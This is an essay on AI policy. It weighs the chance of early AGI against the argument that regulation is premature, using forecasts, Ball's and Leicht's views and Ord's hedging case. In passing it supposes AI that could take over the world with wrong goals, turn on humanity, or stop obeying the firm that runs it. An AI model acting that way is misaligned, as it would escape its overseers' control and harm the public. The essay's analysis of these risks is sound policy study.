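# The chance of early AGI as an answer to the claim that AI regulation is premature

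## The dispute and how to read a forecast of AGI

The premature-regulation argument is the claim that governments should not yet write rules for the most advanced AI, because systems as capable as people are decades away or because nobody knows what form they will take. A legislator can accept this argument without thinking AI is harmless. The worry is that rules written now would be designed for the wrong systems, burden the industry for little gain in safety, and draw attention away from the problems AI already causes. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) quotes a blunt early version from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

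People who favour acting early can accept a distant central date for AGI and still reject the claim that regulation is premature. A forecast with a distant central date can also include a real chance of much earlier arrival. In 2021, for example, Eli Lifland put the chance of AGI at about 50% by 2060 and more than 10% by 2036, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Competent institutions take years to build. The time from deciding on an institution or a rule to its working well is its lead time, and if that is long, a government that waits until the danger looks close will have nothing ready. On this reasoning, the chance of early arrival should guide policy, and the central date matters much less.

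### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters define the threshold differently, which changes the dates they predict. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, uses a high threshold. The milestone in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a later milestone, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain.

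Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings on a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some world-changing technology would qualify, as would AI that could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at roughly the same cost as humans. Sufficiently powerful surveillance or autonomous weapons might also qualify. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before AGI, because a system that sped up a handful of sciences could transform the world while remaining poor at much of what people do.

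The term "high-level machine intelligence" comes from surveys of experts. In the 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that Karnofsky consulted, it meant a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues later used the same term for a higher standard. They asked when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a question the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). A machine could meet the 2014 standard many years before it met the later one. So a sceptic who puts AGI thirty years off and a forecaster who gives transformative AI a one in ten chance within a decade may not be contradicting each other.

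None of these thresholds is sharp, and they become less clear as AI approaches them. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing systems already count as AGI; he would use a stricter definition but thinks the point is debatable. He prefers to forecast when AI will change civilisation, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* objected that people will argue for years over whether such a change has happened. Ord replied that precise milestones have problems too. A forecast of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs depends on how hard the last 1% turn out to be, and some of those may stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility, whatever AI can do. This is a practical problem for legislation, because a statute triggered by "AGI" would need a test that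 forecasters have not agreed on.

### Reading a distribution

A proper forecast of AGI is a probability distribution over arrival dates. *F(t)* is the probability a forecaster gives to AGI arriving by date *t*. The median estimate is the date at which *F* reaches 50%, and the tenth and ninetieth percentiles are the dates at which it reaches 10% and 90%. The mode is the single most likely year. The early-arrival probability, or early tail, is *F* at some date well before the median, usually ten years from now.

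Two forecasters can give the same median year for AGI but very different chances of its arriving early. Both might name 2050, with one giving a 15% chance of AGI in the next ten years and the other 1%. They would then have very different reasons for or against starting to build a testing agency.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, publishes his whole probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord uses it to show how much a single year leaves out. In the version Ord reported in March 2026, the most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only 27% on arrival by then. His median was 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by sometime in 2027 and a 10% chance of a date after about 2050. Ord also split the distribution by US presidential term, and adding up his figures gives the cumulative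 probability.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | |

Kokotajlo is one of the best-known people who expect AGI early, yet he put about a quarter of his probability on the years after January 2037. His forecast has a long tail of later dates, with the tenth percentile about three years before the median and the ninetieth twenty or more years after it. Most published forecasts of AGI have this shape, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it by decades.

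The table also shows how the forecast would change if no such system existed by January 2029 and Kokotajlo had learned nothing else. The first 28% would drop out, and dividing the rest by the remaining 72% would raise the chance for the next presidential term from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%. His most likely year would have passed, and newspapers would probably call the forecast a failure, even though he had given a 72% chance that no such system would exist by then.

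In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began and 2028 by publication; Lifland's was 2031. When their group, the AI Futures Project, released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the date had moved later. The group said that some of them had treated 2027 as a confident prediction, and that some had compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with an output of the new model that used Lifland's median settings, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to December 2030, but the comparison in the press did not measure that change.

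The forecasters bear some of the blame. A participant in the Forum discussion thought it unwise to put the most likely year in the title of a public document, because many people would dismiss the whole group once 2027 passed. One of the scenario's authors replied that the mode was a fair choice so long as it lay between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the group was open about it. That standard is reasonable for readers who look up the percentiles, but few do. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) appeared under a headline saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That phrase describes the early end of a range, but readers can easily mistake it for a predicted date. Someone in the Forum discussion suggested quoting the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile together, as American universities do with admitted students' test scores.

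Kokotajlo's figures change often. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again. A reader's comment on the August post gives Kokotajlo's new median as November 2028. Since August, the project has also stated its forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. On that assumption, the forecasts describe what a legislator can expect if the state does nothing, and a later arrival under strict rules would not show that they were wrong.

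### From 2016 to 2026

Ten years ago, the burden of proof was on anyone who took early AGI seriously. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, opened *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) with the example of a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

Karnofsky wrote the post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. Expert surveys supported this estimate, but he gave them little weight because he thought respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei (now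 chief executive of Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were trying to list the main kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not look especially long. Several of the problems seemed likely to share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers were friends rather than a representative sample, that the conversations were undocumented, and that the attempt at forecasting might be "an entirely futile exercise". But he claimed that 10% meant more than a refusal to say no. He gave a lower chance, 5% or less over the same 20 years, to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat.

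The argument at that time, as Toner describes it, was between people who thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing, and people who saw no evidence that it would come within 30 and thought preparing was a waste of effort. Toner calls both positions sensible. Forecasts then moved earlier, though a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI still found medians from 2043 to beyond 2100, depending on the method. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 at the start of 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 by January 2026. When Toner published her essay in April 2025, many of those with "long" timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, as the "short" camp once had.

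One reader of Toner's essay doubted that the change had spread far beyond technology circles. The reader wrote that a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone recently asked them whether AI might soon take over their jobs. The anecdote is poor evidence about when AGI will come, but better evidence about the opinions a legislator is likely to hear. It also helps explain why the claim that AGI is decades away has lasted longer than the forecasts that once supported it.

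Forecasters now disagree less than the old labels suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who has long been among the forecasters more sceptical of early dates. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives that more than 50%. Erdil's two figures refer to different events, so they are not points on one curve. Still, he combines a distant median with a substantial near-term risk, and the case for early action depends on that combination.

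### What "regulation" covers

Restrictive rules limit the development or release of AI systems or attach conditions to it. The standard example is a licence that a company must obtain before training a large model. Capacity-building measures let a government know more and act faster later. They include reporting duties, public bodies that can test models, and the hiring of people who understand them. In a typical example, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that AI companies publish information on how far they have automated their own research, so that outsiders can study the trend and policymakers can respond. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on technical ways to verify what others are doing with AI. It says its international proposals aim to create option value, which is the gain from keeping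 a choice open until more is known.

The premature-regulation argument is much stronger against the licence than against the testing body. A licensing scheme built around the wrong kind of system can shape an industry for years and be hard to undo, which economists call path dependence. If a government hires forty engineers for a testing body too early, it mostly loses their salaries. Earlier supporters of preparing also largely wanted to build capacity. Toner's account of their aims starts with safety research and includes better security against theft at AI companies. The aim closest to a restriction is international consensus on which systems are too dangerous to build or deploy.

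In practice, building government capacity and restricting AI companies overlap. Even a light reporting duty is a legal burden, and a testing programme becomes a licensing requirement once a company must wait for the result before releasing its model. Capacity can also be built in order to restrict. In July 2026, by the IFP's count, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A sceptic may reasonably suspect that a government able to slow this research will do so.

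## The case for waiting

Opponents of early AI rules argue that AGI is distant, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that early rules are hard to undo. In debate, people often combine these three arguments into "it is too early", but they rest on different facts, and only the first depends on AGI arriving late.

### Distance

Andrew Ng's remark about Mars sums up the argument from distance, and the economist Robin Hanson has set out the reasoning behind it. In 2017, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asked why society should worry about controlling AI "many decades or centuries" before such systems may appear. Because people understood little about how these systems would be built or what would motivate them, he proposed mostly waiting and dealing with any problems later. His argument also covers regulation, since he was answering people who wanted closer monitoring and tighter limits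 on AI research as well as more work on safe design.

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that spending money on AI risk now requires a compelling reason, because people will know more about the problem later and the money has other uses. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post, he added that money invested today will pay for far more analysis later, when people can also see in detail how AI does the jobs where losing control of it would matter.

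This point is stronger the longer the wait. Suppose a foundation has $1 million for research on controlling advanced AI and can earn 5% a year above inflation. If nobody needs the research for forty years, the money can grow to about $7 million. If people need it in ten years, the money can grow to about $1.6 million at most, and less in practice, because the foundation has to stop saving well before then to leave time for the research. A forecaster who gives AGI a real chance of arriving within the decade therefore has a direct answer to Hanson's advice to save.

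An early date would not completely persuade Hanson, because he also expects AI to improve gradually, with many competing suppliers, and thinks ordinary institutions can handle that kind of technology. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. Firms and armies already guard against managers who stop obeying their owners or governments, and liability insurance can cover much of the harm to bystanders. In his 2017 post, he says he would change his mind if a sudden local "intelligence explosion" might come soon, in which one small team's AI improves itself within hours to months until it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thinks this is very unlikely, because innovation has usually come in many small steps.

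His evidence for gradual progress is now old, dating from five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. He pointed out then that the leading machine-learning systems were close to one another in ability and improving gradually, and that AI made up less than 5% of the economy. He also said he did not mind groups exploring unlikely scenarios, as long as their small budgets were in proportion to the chances. He had sudden explosions in mind, but the same rule applied to timing would justify a good deal of preparation for a one in ten chance of AGI within ten years.

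### Unknown form

A legislator who expects AGI within five years may still not know what to write in the statute. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, illustrated the problem with the rule that a man carrying a flag had to walk in front of early motor cars. In an interview, *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she explained that the people who wanted the flag were thinking of runaway horses, but an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch for the flag instead of the car, so they were unprepared for fast traffic once the flag was gone. Howell fears that AI rules will likewise guard against the dangers of an older technology and give the public a false sense of security.

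Howell thought developers already had good reason to avoid harm, and cited a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how much AI was used. But if the past is as poor a guide to AI as she says, a low count for the systems of 2023 can't offer much reassurance about later ones.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* proposes a procedure to keep regulators from adopting solutions before they understand the problem, a habit it calls "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase borrowed from William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Under this procedure, regulators should show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives and rank them. The first step calls for hard evidence of a substantial and usually systemic failure. Regulators can collect such evidence on discrimination by hiring software but not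 on a system that nobody has built, so a strict reading of the test would postpone any rule on AGI until after the first serious harm. However, the paper accepts that existential risks may need special and more aggressive solutions if the danger proves large enough.

*A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay by Anton Leicht, gives the most detailed evidence for the argument. Leicht writes on AI policy and does not oppose regulation. The essay appeared just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht was glad the moratorium failed. But he thought its supporters had raised a good question about when it is too early to regulate a technology that changes this quickly, and he looked for an answer in two recent attempts to regulate it.

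Early drafts of the EU AI Act focused on deployed systems, meaning AI products as people use them. During the drafting, the leading companies moved to powerful general-purpose models, each of which can be used in thousands of products. Lawmakers added a section on these models at the last minute. It set a compute threshold, which singles out a model for regulation if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it, and duties that a developer had to meet before releasing the model.

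The threshold made sense at the time because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and a company knows how much computation it has used before it releases anything. Then developers found that a finished model gives better answers if it computes for longer on each question, a method called inference scaling. A threshold based on training does not count that computation, so a model with a modest training run can fall below the threshold and still outperform a larger one above it. Companies also began to release their models as a stream of updates, which made it less clear what "before release" meant. Leicht concludes that these changes left the thresholds and the pre-release duties "onerous and confusing". Officials had to adjust them again through a Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply.

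Leicht's other example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The bill, which the governor vetoed, also used a compute threshold. He argues that if it had become law, officials applying it a year later would have struggled to say which models were at the technical frontier.

The European case is better evidence than the Californian one, because California's threshold never took effect and Leicht can only predict that it would have failed. Europe's experience supports him more on how quickly rules become outdated than on how hard they are to correct. Technical change overtook the drafters twice during a single legislative process, which is a strong reason to distrust any rule built around the current method. But officials then adjusted the rule, so Europe was not stuck with its first attempt, although companies faced confusion and extra work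 in the meantime.

Leicht also asks whether governments could see the next change coming. They could watch where companies put their computing power, but the same chips work for almost any approach, and their owners can rent them out in small amounts. Nobody could have used public data on chips to predict the move to inference scaling. Published research sometimes gives years of warning, but sometimes a new method first becomes known through a finished product. Effects on jobs and growth are easier to measure, but they come late. A new method can improve AI's abilities almost overnight, and a small further gain might be enough for AI to start contributing to AI research on a large scale. Governments may therefore not learn that a technical approach needs regulating until the most dangerous period has begun.

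This last point is as much an argument against waiting as against early rules. Leicht accepts this and rejects what he calls paralysed inaction. But he admits that, beyond the easy first steps, he would have no strong answer if the US government asked him for an ideal policy. He does not know whether the law should apply to models, systems or companies, or whether it should set rules in advance or create incentives through liability afterwards.

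In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes long interviews on AI, Dean Ball gave an example of how AI may still change. Ball was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Many researchers want AI that keeps learning new skills after its release. Developers might achieve this by giving a model a very large working memory, perhaps 50 million tokens (fragments of text), while its internal settings stay fixed. Ball thinks governing such a model would not be very different from governing today's models. Or developers might find a way for the model to change its own settings as it works. A month after release, it would then no longer be the system that was tested. Ball does not want to commit the law to either possibility.

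### Path dependence

Ball thought most proposals for governing AI were premature, even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or perhaps 90%. He thought a general version might come in five to ten years or slightly longer. By superintelligence he meant something robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains. He doubted it would have godlike powers over the physical world, and he rated the risk of an AI turning on humanity as low but above zero. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, and his main fear was that early rules would lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome everyone wanted to avoid.

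Ball's main example of a rule aimed at the wrong problem is a restriction on open-source AI. When a developer publishes a model so that anyone can run and alter it, dangerous people can use it too, and a legislature worried about misuse might restrict the practice. Ball worries more that a few AI companies will become so rich that ordinary people lose their bargaining power, and widely available models might be one of the best protections against that. A law passed to prevent misuse could remove this protection before people knew they needed it. He was not certain of this either, and said that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible. He argues that the right law depends on whether AI companies will come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil, which nobody yet knows.

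In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025), Ball gives compute thresholds as an example of the wrong tool. He expects them to age badly and would regulate companies instead of models. He would identify the relevant companies by their spending on research and development, which they record carefully and have no wish to understate because it is tax-deductible. Supervision would then work as it does for banks, where an official can tell a bank that a practice looks risky even if it is legal, and come back in six months to see what the bank has done about it.

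Ball also fears that professions would use a regulator created early to protect their jobs from AI. In his scenario, a state sets up a body to oversee the leading AI companies, with a narrow mandate covering catastrophes. Once AI threatens the jobs of teachers, actors and therapists, their organisations look for any public power that can slow it down, and the new body is an obvious candidate. He points to Illinois and Nevada, which have passed laws against chatbots providing mental health services. If Ball is right about the motive, those laws show that legislatures will shield a profession from AI. They are weaker evidence that a profession would take over a safety regulator, because that didn't happen in either state.

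The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether it was irresponsible to hold such a forecast and leave it out of policy advice. Ball said he would bet on his forecast in financial markets, but that 60% or 70% confidence in a prediction was not enough to justify rules for millions of people. Wiblin then asked whether holding back gave the best expected result, given the risk of being mistaken, and Ball agreed that it did. He also expects AGI to change government, and sees little sense in having ageing agencies regulate a technology that may soon make better agencies possible. He thinks waiting does little harm in the meantime because existing law, with some difficult adaptation, can deal with current models. He had written as much a few days earlier in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025).

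Ball does support early action against some future technologies. He approves of the standards governments have already set for encryption that quantum computers could not break, because experts know almost exactly what such a computer would do to existing codes and what would stop it. He puts much of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class. For him, whether to act early depends much more on how well people understand the threat than on when they expect it to arrive.

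Events in 2026 made the argument harder to defend. In April Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking ability, and the White House intervened in its release. *Government control of AI has begun*, an article in Transformer, notes that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release and no set threshold for doing so. It quotes Ball calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Rinehart (2026), also writing for AEI, dates the end of the administration's hands-off policy to Mythos. By May, Ball was writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) that the state would of course have a major role in AI's future.

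The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview from June 2026, records Ball's alarm at a new programme for testing models before release, which intelligence agencies would run under classified standards. The programme was voluntary, but he feared that officials would eventually test models the public had never heard of against standards nobody could disclose. Without a statute, officials improvised under pressure, and improvised measures can set precedents just as statutes can. Waiting therefore had not kept the government's options open in the way the argument from path dependence assumes.

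### What Ball and Leicht would do now

Ball began writing against California's SB 1047 in February 2024, about a day after its text appeared. The original plan included a regulator to oversee the leading companies, an idea he considered very dangerous. Legislators amended the bill several times, and by the end he was only moderately opposed. He still thought its liability provisions premature, disliked its threshold of 10^26 training operations, and was less sure than its supporters about the exact nature of the catastrophic risks.

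About a month after the final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was near. In 2025 he backed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, even though it kept the compute threshold. He said the delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare disasters, and a supporter of SB 1047 would also have expected the year to pass without one.

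SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their most powerful models, but let the companies choose the safeguards. Ball defended this approach in February 2026 in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He took seriously the possibility that automated AI research would lead to superintelligence within a few months to two years of starting in earnest. He still opposed compulsory safety and security standards for now, because he doubted that officials could design good ones and thought that bad ones would probably make companies' practices worse.

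He complained that under the two laws, nobody checks whether companies follow their own published plans. He compared this to requiring companies to publish accounts in a world without auditors. He wanted private organisations, under federal oversight, to verify the companies' claims. Early drafts of both laws had required audits but did not settle who would do them or what qualifications auditors would need, and he thought legislators were probably right to remove those clauses. He expected the idea of private audits to be ready within a year or two.

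Ball disclosed an unpaid role advising a verification institute and a small stake in a start-up that insures AI. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a policy team. He held these views before he took the job, but he now works for one of the companies that stricter rules would bind.

Leicht would start with much the same policies. He supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, published safety plans and outside testing. These are useful whichever technical approach succeeds, and they also help officials find out which approach they are facing. He would also build up the state's capacity and society's resilience. He opposes a moratorium on new laws because the government might need to act quickly.

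He does not think this programme is enough, because the stakes go well beyond transparency. He thinks few politicians will champion the issue if they are told that AI is the riskiest technology ever made and then asked only for a reporting rule. He also doubts that laws that take effect only when AI reaches some measured level would work. He wants advocates to develop better ideas for comprehensive regulation, which is more demanding than waiting.

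### How far a chance of early arrival answers them

A rough calculation shows how the chance of early AGI affects a government's choice between passing a restrictive rule today and waiting. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives before a government that waited would have a suitable rule in force, and *q* the chance that a rule written today would suit the AI of the following years. Let *B* be the benefit of having a suitable rule when AGI arrives, and *C* the harm from an unsuitable one. If we ignore ordinary compliance costs, passing the rule today is worth about *pqB* − (1 − *q*)*C*. The rule is worth passing if *B* is more than (1 − *q*)/(*pq*) times *C*.

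Hanson's argument that AGI is far off amounts to a claim that *p* is tiny. Leicht's evidence suggests that *q* is low, and Ball adds that *C* is high. The figures below are invented to show how the variables interact.

| Chance AGI arrives first (*p*) | Chance the rule fits (*q*) | How many times larger than *C* the benefit *B* must be |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 200 |
| 20% | 20% | 20 |
| 20% | 60% | 3.3 |
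| 20% | 90% | 0.6 |

Raising the chance of early arrival from 2% to 20% makes the rule ten times easier to justify, and someone who objected only that AGI was far off should change their mind by about that much. Someone who doubts that the rule will fit still has a serious objection, because the rule remains four times as likely to be unsuitable as suitable. The bottom row is closer to the case of a reporting duty, which does not depend much on how AI works. That helps explain why Ball and Leicht can support transparency laws and still think that comprehensive regulation should wait. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to making this calculation at all, since they think nobody can estimate numbers like *p* reliably enough to base law on them.

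If AGI arrives in three years, it will probably resemble today's systems more than if it arrives in thirty, so a rule written now is most likely to fit in the cases where a government would most need it. Ball's change of mind in 2024 followed this pattern, as o1-preview made the risks look closer and gave him a clearer idea of what they would be. Early arrival doesn't guarantee a good fit, though, since the EU's drafters fell behind the technology within a few years, while AGI was still some way off.

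Early AGI would both strengthen and weaken the path-dependence argument for waiting. If AGI is close, a legislature has less time to repair a bad rule before it matters, which makes Ball's worry more pressing. But he also wants to wait for better institutions, some of which he expects AI to make possible, and AGI might arrive before anyone has built them.

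## The reply: a real chance of early arrival and slow institutions

The case for preparing early, which Toner's essay traces to the years before ChatGPT, has kept much the same reasoning while the forecast dates have moved. It has four premises:

1. Even forecasters who expect AGI late give it a real chance of arriving within about ten years.
2. Competent public institutions take years to build.
3. The uncertainty about the date will not clear early enough for a government to start then.
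4. Being unprepared when AGI arrives costs far more than preparing too early.

The conclusion is that governments should start preparing now.

In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) start from similar assumptions but also state one that the list takes for granted, which is that a transformative technology with military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. Hanson would disagree, since he expects owners, competitors and insurers to provide most of the oversight. Winter and Bullock reply that many people now think governments overregulated nuclear power, but hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. The comparison is persuasive if AI turns out to have military uses on that scale, but less so for a system that only does office work cheaply.

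### What each premise contributes

If there were no real chance of AGI arriving early, opponents would be right that regulation is premature. If AGI were certain to be at least thirty years away and a good institution took ten years to build, a government could wait twenty years and lose nothing. But the chance doesn't have to be large. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a short post, relies on a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. Most published forecasts of AGI are well above that, but the lower the figure, the more the case depends on how bad it would be to be unprepared when AGI arrives.

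Because institutions take time to build, a chance of AGI in several years' time matters today. Let *F(t)* be the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years from today, and let *L* be the number of years a government needs to build the institutions. If it starts today, the chance that AGI arrives before it finishes is *F(L)*. If it starts after *s* years, the chance is *F(s + L)*. Waiting *s* years therefore adds *F(s + L)* − *F(L)* to that chance.

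In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and his median is 2038. He counts AI as transformative once it is doubling the rate of progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Suppose an institution takes five years to build. If a government starts in 2026, the chance that transformative AI arrives first is about 20%. If it waits until 2033, whatever happens in the meantime, the chance is 50%. If the institution took only a few weeks to build, delay would be almost harmless, because the government could wait for a clear sign and then act.

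The formula also shows a limit of the reply. Starting today does not help in the first 20% of cases, because AI arrives before the institution is ready. A minister who expects AGI in two years has little reason to rely on an agency that needs five to be ready, and should look for measures that work sooner.

The premise about uncertainty matters because a government might learn the date of AGI's arrival over time. In *'We simply do not know'* (2024), Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who writes on risk, observes that people can often put numbers on a danger after studying it for longer, which may be a reason to delay. Until 2023, US agencies were officially advised to consider putting off a decision while they collected missing data, but also warned that delay has costs. Sunstein adds that an agency usually can't calculate those costs, because it lacks the information it is waiting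 for. If a reliable warning of AGI always came at least one lead time in advance, waiting for it would be the best policy.

The classic argument against expecting such a warning is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. It draws on an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were sitting. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students in groups responded much less often. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people respond to it readily because everyone agrees that it is a reason to leave. Yudkowsky argues that there is no comparable event for AGI, one that everyone would agree is a reason to act.

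People can also have good data and refuse to believe what it implies. Winter and Bullock point out that for more than a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

The strongest version of this premise, that governments will get no usable warning, now looks wrong. Ball took o1-preview as a warning, and the White House took Mythos as one, but officials then had to improvise. It is therefore still plausible that the warnings governments act on come too late for them to respond well, which is a weaker version of the premise. The Mythos case alone can't establish that as a rule, but it is the best recent evidence.

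A minority chance of early AGI can decide the matter because of the premise that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If the two were equally bad, a government would do best to plan for the median date. Noam Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, defends a similar asymmetry in legal terms. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict and seems obvious afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt argues that standard risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to measure, and that AI companies won't correct this mistake because they don't bear the cost of harm spread across society. He wants cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

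### Ord's volcano

Ord bases his version of the argument on the disagreement among forecasters. Anyone confident in a narrow range of dates must believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. Ord thinks this is unreasonable, since between equals the other side is right about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence. He concludes that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

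Ord suspects that many disputes about dates come from people describing different parts of the same distribution. Someone worried about extinction says that AI could transform the world within a few years, while someone more conservative says that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both are true of Ord's own forecast. A supporter and an opponent of regulation could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which part of the distribution should guide the law.

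Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to believe whichever date is convenient because a wide range of dates is credible. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, the mayor carries on as if it will. But both outcomes are credible, so the town's plan has to allow for an eruption too. By the same reasoning, a minister would be wrong to assume that AGI is certain to arrive next year.

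The volcano comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do. A mayor knows roughly what an eruption does to a town and that evacuation routes will be useful. Legislators don't have that kind of knowledge about AGI, as Leicht's account of the EU's AI Act showed. So the comparison is a good answer to someone who would ignore a one in five chance because the event probably won't happen, but it offers much less support for any particular rule.

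The second mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to clear until the events are upon us, when it will be too late for anything except knee-jerk responses. A government that waits may therefore be left with only blunt options. For instance, officials who already have staff to test a model may be able to ask for one dangerous ability to be fixed, while officials without such staff may have to either stop the release or allow it and hope for the best. Winter and Bullock think this should worry the industry too, because an unprepared government might regulate harshly and incompetently, harming companies without protecting the public.

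Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon. A government that gave early arrival a 20% chance might devote more than a fifth of its effort to that case. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He also suspects that people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, and may in effect be betting on an early date.

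Ord argues against betting on an early date because the world could look very different if AGI comes late. By 2035 the leading companies and the main technical methods may have changed. US export controls on advanced chips will by then have given China 13 years of incentive to build its own chip industry. Ord says the officials who drafted the controls considered this danger but were focused on shorter timelines. A law written around today's companies could also go wrong if AGI comes late, so Ord's advice to hedge doesn't justify every measure that would help if AGI came soon.

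Slow projects can also be worthwhile under a broad forecast. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect on the world. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same calculation applies to a public institution that takes five years to build. On Ord's figures, it would be ready in time in four cases out of five, so it can be worth founding even though AGI could arrive first.

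In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the Forethought essay, one reader accepted Ord's broad distribution but thought most people should concentrate on early dates. The reader argued that early arrival is more dangerous and that it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. The reader also argued that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if AGI comes early. This last claim is plausible for a team that tests models, but less so for a restriction that names today's methods.

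### Making the 10% year the headline

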